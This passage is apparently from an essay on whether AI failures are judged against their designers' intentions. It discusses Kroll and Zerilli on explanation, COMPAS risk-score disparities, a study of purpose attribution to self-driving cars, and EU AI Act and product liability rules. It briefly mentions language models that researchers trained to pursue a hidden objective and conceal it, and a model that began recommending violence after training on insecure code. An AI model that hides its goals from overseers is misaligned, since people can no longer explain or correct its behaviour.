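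A specification can also be flawed. Kroll distinguishes whether a system is faithful to its specification from whether the specification meets the goals behind it. Suppose a company's specification told its chatbot never to express doubt. If the chatbot then confidently stated a wrong birthday, it would conform to the specification but still fail the person who asked. To explain what had gone wrong, we would have to cite the purpose behind the specification or the interests of the chatbot's users.

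Tests complicate this further, because software engineers often treat them as a system's most up-to-date specification. If OpenAI chose between models by using benchmarks that reward guessing, those benchmarks would be a second standard alongside the Model Spec, and a guess could meet them while violating the Spec.

A standard based on intentions can change while the model stays the same. If OpenAI revised the Model Spec tomorrow to allow something it now forbids, an output that counts as a bug today might no longer be one, much as moving the vending machine to Panama changed which of its responses were mistakes. Developers and users also set part of the standard, because under the Model Spec, models should follow their instructions within limits.

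We don't need to cite anyone's intentions to say that an answer is false, that a program crashes, or that following some advice would break the law. These judgements are often enough for a complaint. We do need to cite intentions to make the narrower charge that the system failed to do what its makers meant it to do.

### What to tell the people affected

Lucie wants to know whether the bank had good reason to refuse her, and she may not care whether SmartCredit has a bug. People disagree about how much the bank must disclose of what SmartCredit's makers were thinking in order to answer her.

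Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of goals and beliefs is often enough. When a city council bans tall buildings, it says it wants to protect nearby parks and believes tall buildings would spoil them. People can then dispute both points, and nobody demands brain scans of the council's members. He thinks machines in similar roles should normally have to meet the same standard. He claims only that something in them can play the same part as beliefs in explaining and predicting what they do, not that they literally have beliefs. Dennett calls this the intentional stance.

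Zerilli's main example is a network that assigns risk scores to prisoners eligible for parole. Its "beliefs" would include the facts about a prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training. Suppose it rates prisoners as high-risk if their offence is above 8 on a ten-point scale and they are over 21. Anyone who knew this could predict a low score for an 18-year-old whose offence was a 7. If the network instead treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, that fact alone would be enough to challenge a score. The explanation is short, and people can use it to predict what the network will do without studying the weights.

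Zerilli concedes that the network's goal, assigning risk scores, is rather trivial. He would attribute to the network whatever aims a person doing the same job would have. The makers' purposes therefore matter only in the choice of job, and a prisoner can challenge the score without being told how they designed the system.

Kroll puts the design first, arguing that no system is wholly inscrutable because somebody must have decided it was fit for some purpose, and others can examine that decision. They can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how anyone knows the system meets the requirements in practice. He thinks an individual right to explanation is a poor remedy because it does little about effects on whole groups.

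His example of a group effect is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black arrestees were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly rated high-risk. ProPublica compared scores with later arrests, so it didn't need to know what the designers wanted. But Kroll attributes the difference to arrest rates combined with a design requirement that a score mean the same level of risk for everyone.

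Suppose, as a simplified example, that in each of two groups, 60% of the people rated high-risk and 20% of those rated low-risk are arrested again.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated high-risk | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| High-risk but not arrested again | 20 | 8 |
| Low-risk and not arrested again | 40 | 64 |
| Share of those not arrested again who were rated high-risk | 20 of 60, or 33% | 8 of 72, or 11% |

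A high rating means the same thing in both groups, but people in Group A who would not be arrested again are three times as likely to get one as their counterparts in the other group. An explanation of a single score would not reveal this. If we know the requirement, we can see that the difference results partly from a choice, and ask whether that choice was right.

Kroll overstates his case when he says that designers consider the behaviours of any artefact while they design and build it. Nobody designing a model to write insecure code expected it to recommend violence. He replies that people can still review and constrain behaviour they didn't foresee, and that they are responsible for using inadequate technology. He may well be right about responsibility, but that doesn't explain the behaviour. Similarly, Lucie can know that SmartCredit is for scoring loan applicants without knowing why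 her score was 550.

Zerilli's account has the opposite weakness. He assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have hidden motives, which is reasonable for a parole classifier but not a safe assumption for language models, since researchers have trained some of them to pursue an objective and conceal it. He also accepts that people need a deeper explanation when a system malfunctions or when its reasons are puzzling. One real system predicted that patients with asthma were *more* likely than others to recover from pneumonia. This was probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. "It believes that asthma patients are at lower risk" would accurately summarise such a system, but a hospital that used the system to decide whom to send home could do great harm.

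Zerilli's kind of explanation is usually more useful for challenging a particular decision, and it requires knowing only the system's broad purpose. Kroll's questions matter more for deciding whether anyone should use the system at all, and answering them requires asking what its makers were trying to do.

### Whose purposes people mention

In ordinary talk, people readily explain what machines do by citing purposes. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, using short animations of traffic. In one, a blue car turns right and stops for pedestrians at a crossing. The researchers asked 54 people to describe the car's actions, explain why it took them rather than others to reach its goal, explain how the situation influenced it, and say what changes would have made it act differently. Half read that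 it was a self-driving car, and the other half read only that it was a car.

Another 382 people then rated 986 of the answers, excluding the plain descriptions. The best predictor of an answer's quality rating was how much it seemed to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions. An explanation that the car acted to obey traffic laws and keep pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained phrases such as "in order to" or "waited to", although searching for them is a fairly crude test.

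People rated answers to the question about how the situation influenced the car about as highly as answers to the question about its goal, so the findings don't mean that people prefer purposes to mechanisms in general. Both did slightly better than answers about what would have changed the car's behaviour, though most answers mixed several kinds of explanation.

Calling the car self-driving made no detectable difference to the ratings. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude from this that people are as willing to attribute goals to autonomous vehicles as to human drivers. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because only the people who wrote the explanations were divided into two groups. The raters' questions always called the car self-driving, so the study can't show whether they would have judged the same explanation differently if they had thought a person was driving.

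These examples bear on the designer requirement because the purposes in them belong to the car. People can be satisfied by the answer that the car wanted to keep pedestrians safe, without being told that an engineer wanted it to. A defender of the requirement could say that the engineers' aims are in the background, as they probably are for a car that obeys traffic laws. But then people can still find an explanation satisfying without having those aims in mind. The ratings also measure only satisfaction, so an explanation about protecting pedestrians might score highly even if the car stopped because its camera had failed.

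### Intended purpose and defects in European law

Lawmakers need a definition of purpose that doesn't depend on what satisfies people. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, an AI system's "intended purpose" is the use that its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, whoever develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under their own name. This intention is public, so a programmer's private hopes don't count. According to the Act's preamble, an AI system's objectives may also differ from its intended purpose.

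This definition helps determine which systems the Act classes as high-risk. SmartCredit is high-risk because it is intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness, but a network with the same weights that a museum displayed as a curiosity would not be. Providers of high-risk systems can't escape all responsibility by describing the purpose narrowly, because they must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside the intended purpose that could be expected from ordinary human behaviour.

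General-purpose models don't fit this scheme well, because it is hard to test a system against a purpose such as "helping with a wide range of tasks". The Act therefore has separate rules for providers of these models, and defines the models by their ability to perform many distinct tasks competently rather than by any particular use. It also allows a system's intended purpose to change later. Suppose an employer sets up a general chatbot to screen job applicants. If the chatbot wasn't already classed as high-risk, this new purpose makes it so, and the Act treats the employer as the provider. This is close to counting deployers among the designers who can confer functions.

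The case is less clear when a manager quietly pastes a few applications into the chatbot and asks which is best. The chatbot's documentation hasn't changed, and the manager hasn't written any. If intended purpose is what the provider's documents say it is, the manager has just used the chatbot for something else. But if this use is enough to change its purpose, many people could become providers without noticing.

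The makers' state of mind can also matter legally when something goes wrong, because some kinds of liability depend on what a person intended or foresaw. Chiappetta and Mahari warn in *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) that AI agents could make such rules hard to apply. A developer may not have had the required mental state, a user may have been too far from the decision, and the system can't bear legal duties itself. They propose a test, not yet validated, that scores each AI system from 0 to 4 on five signs of intentional behaviour, including purpose and foresight, so that people can supervise high-scoring systems more closely.

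Product liability avoids much of this problem, since an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, expressly counts software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

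This standard differs from the maker's intention. A self-driving car may be defective even if it brakes exactly as its engineers intended, because it may still stop too late to avoid hitting a child, while harmless behaviour they never intended need not make it defective. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability just by saying that it didn't know what its network had learned. Member states may allow a defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, but this depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what the manufacturer knew.

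The preamble still lists a product's intended purpose among the factors that affect how much safety the public can expect. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A network sold to detect pedestrians and apply the brakes could therefore be defective because it failed to do so, even if the car would have been acceptably safe without it.

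The directive also helps claimants who can't explain how a product works. If a claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can rebut this. The claimant doesn't need to examine the weights or find out what the engineers intended. Whether a malfunction is obvious depends on what people expect of that kind of product.

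None of this would help Lucie much, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not the refusal of a mortgage. The AI Act comes closer to what she wanted. It gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, so the bank would have to tell her what part SmartCredit played and what the main elements of the decision were.
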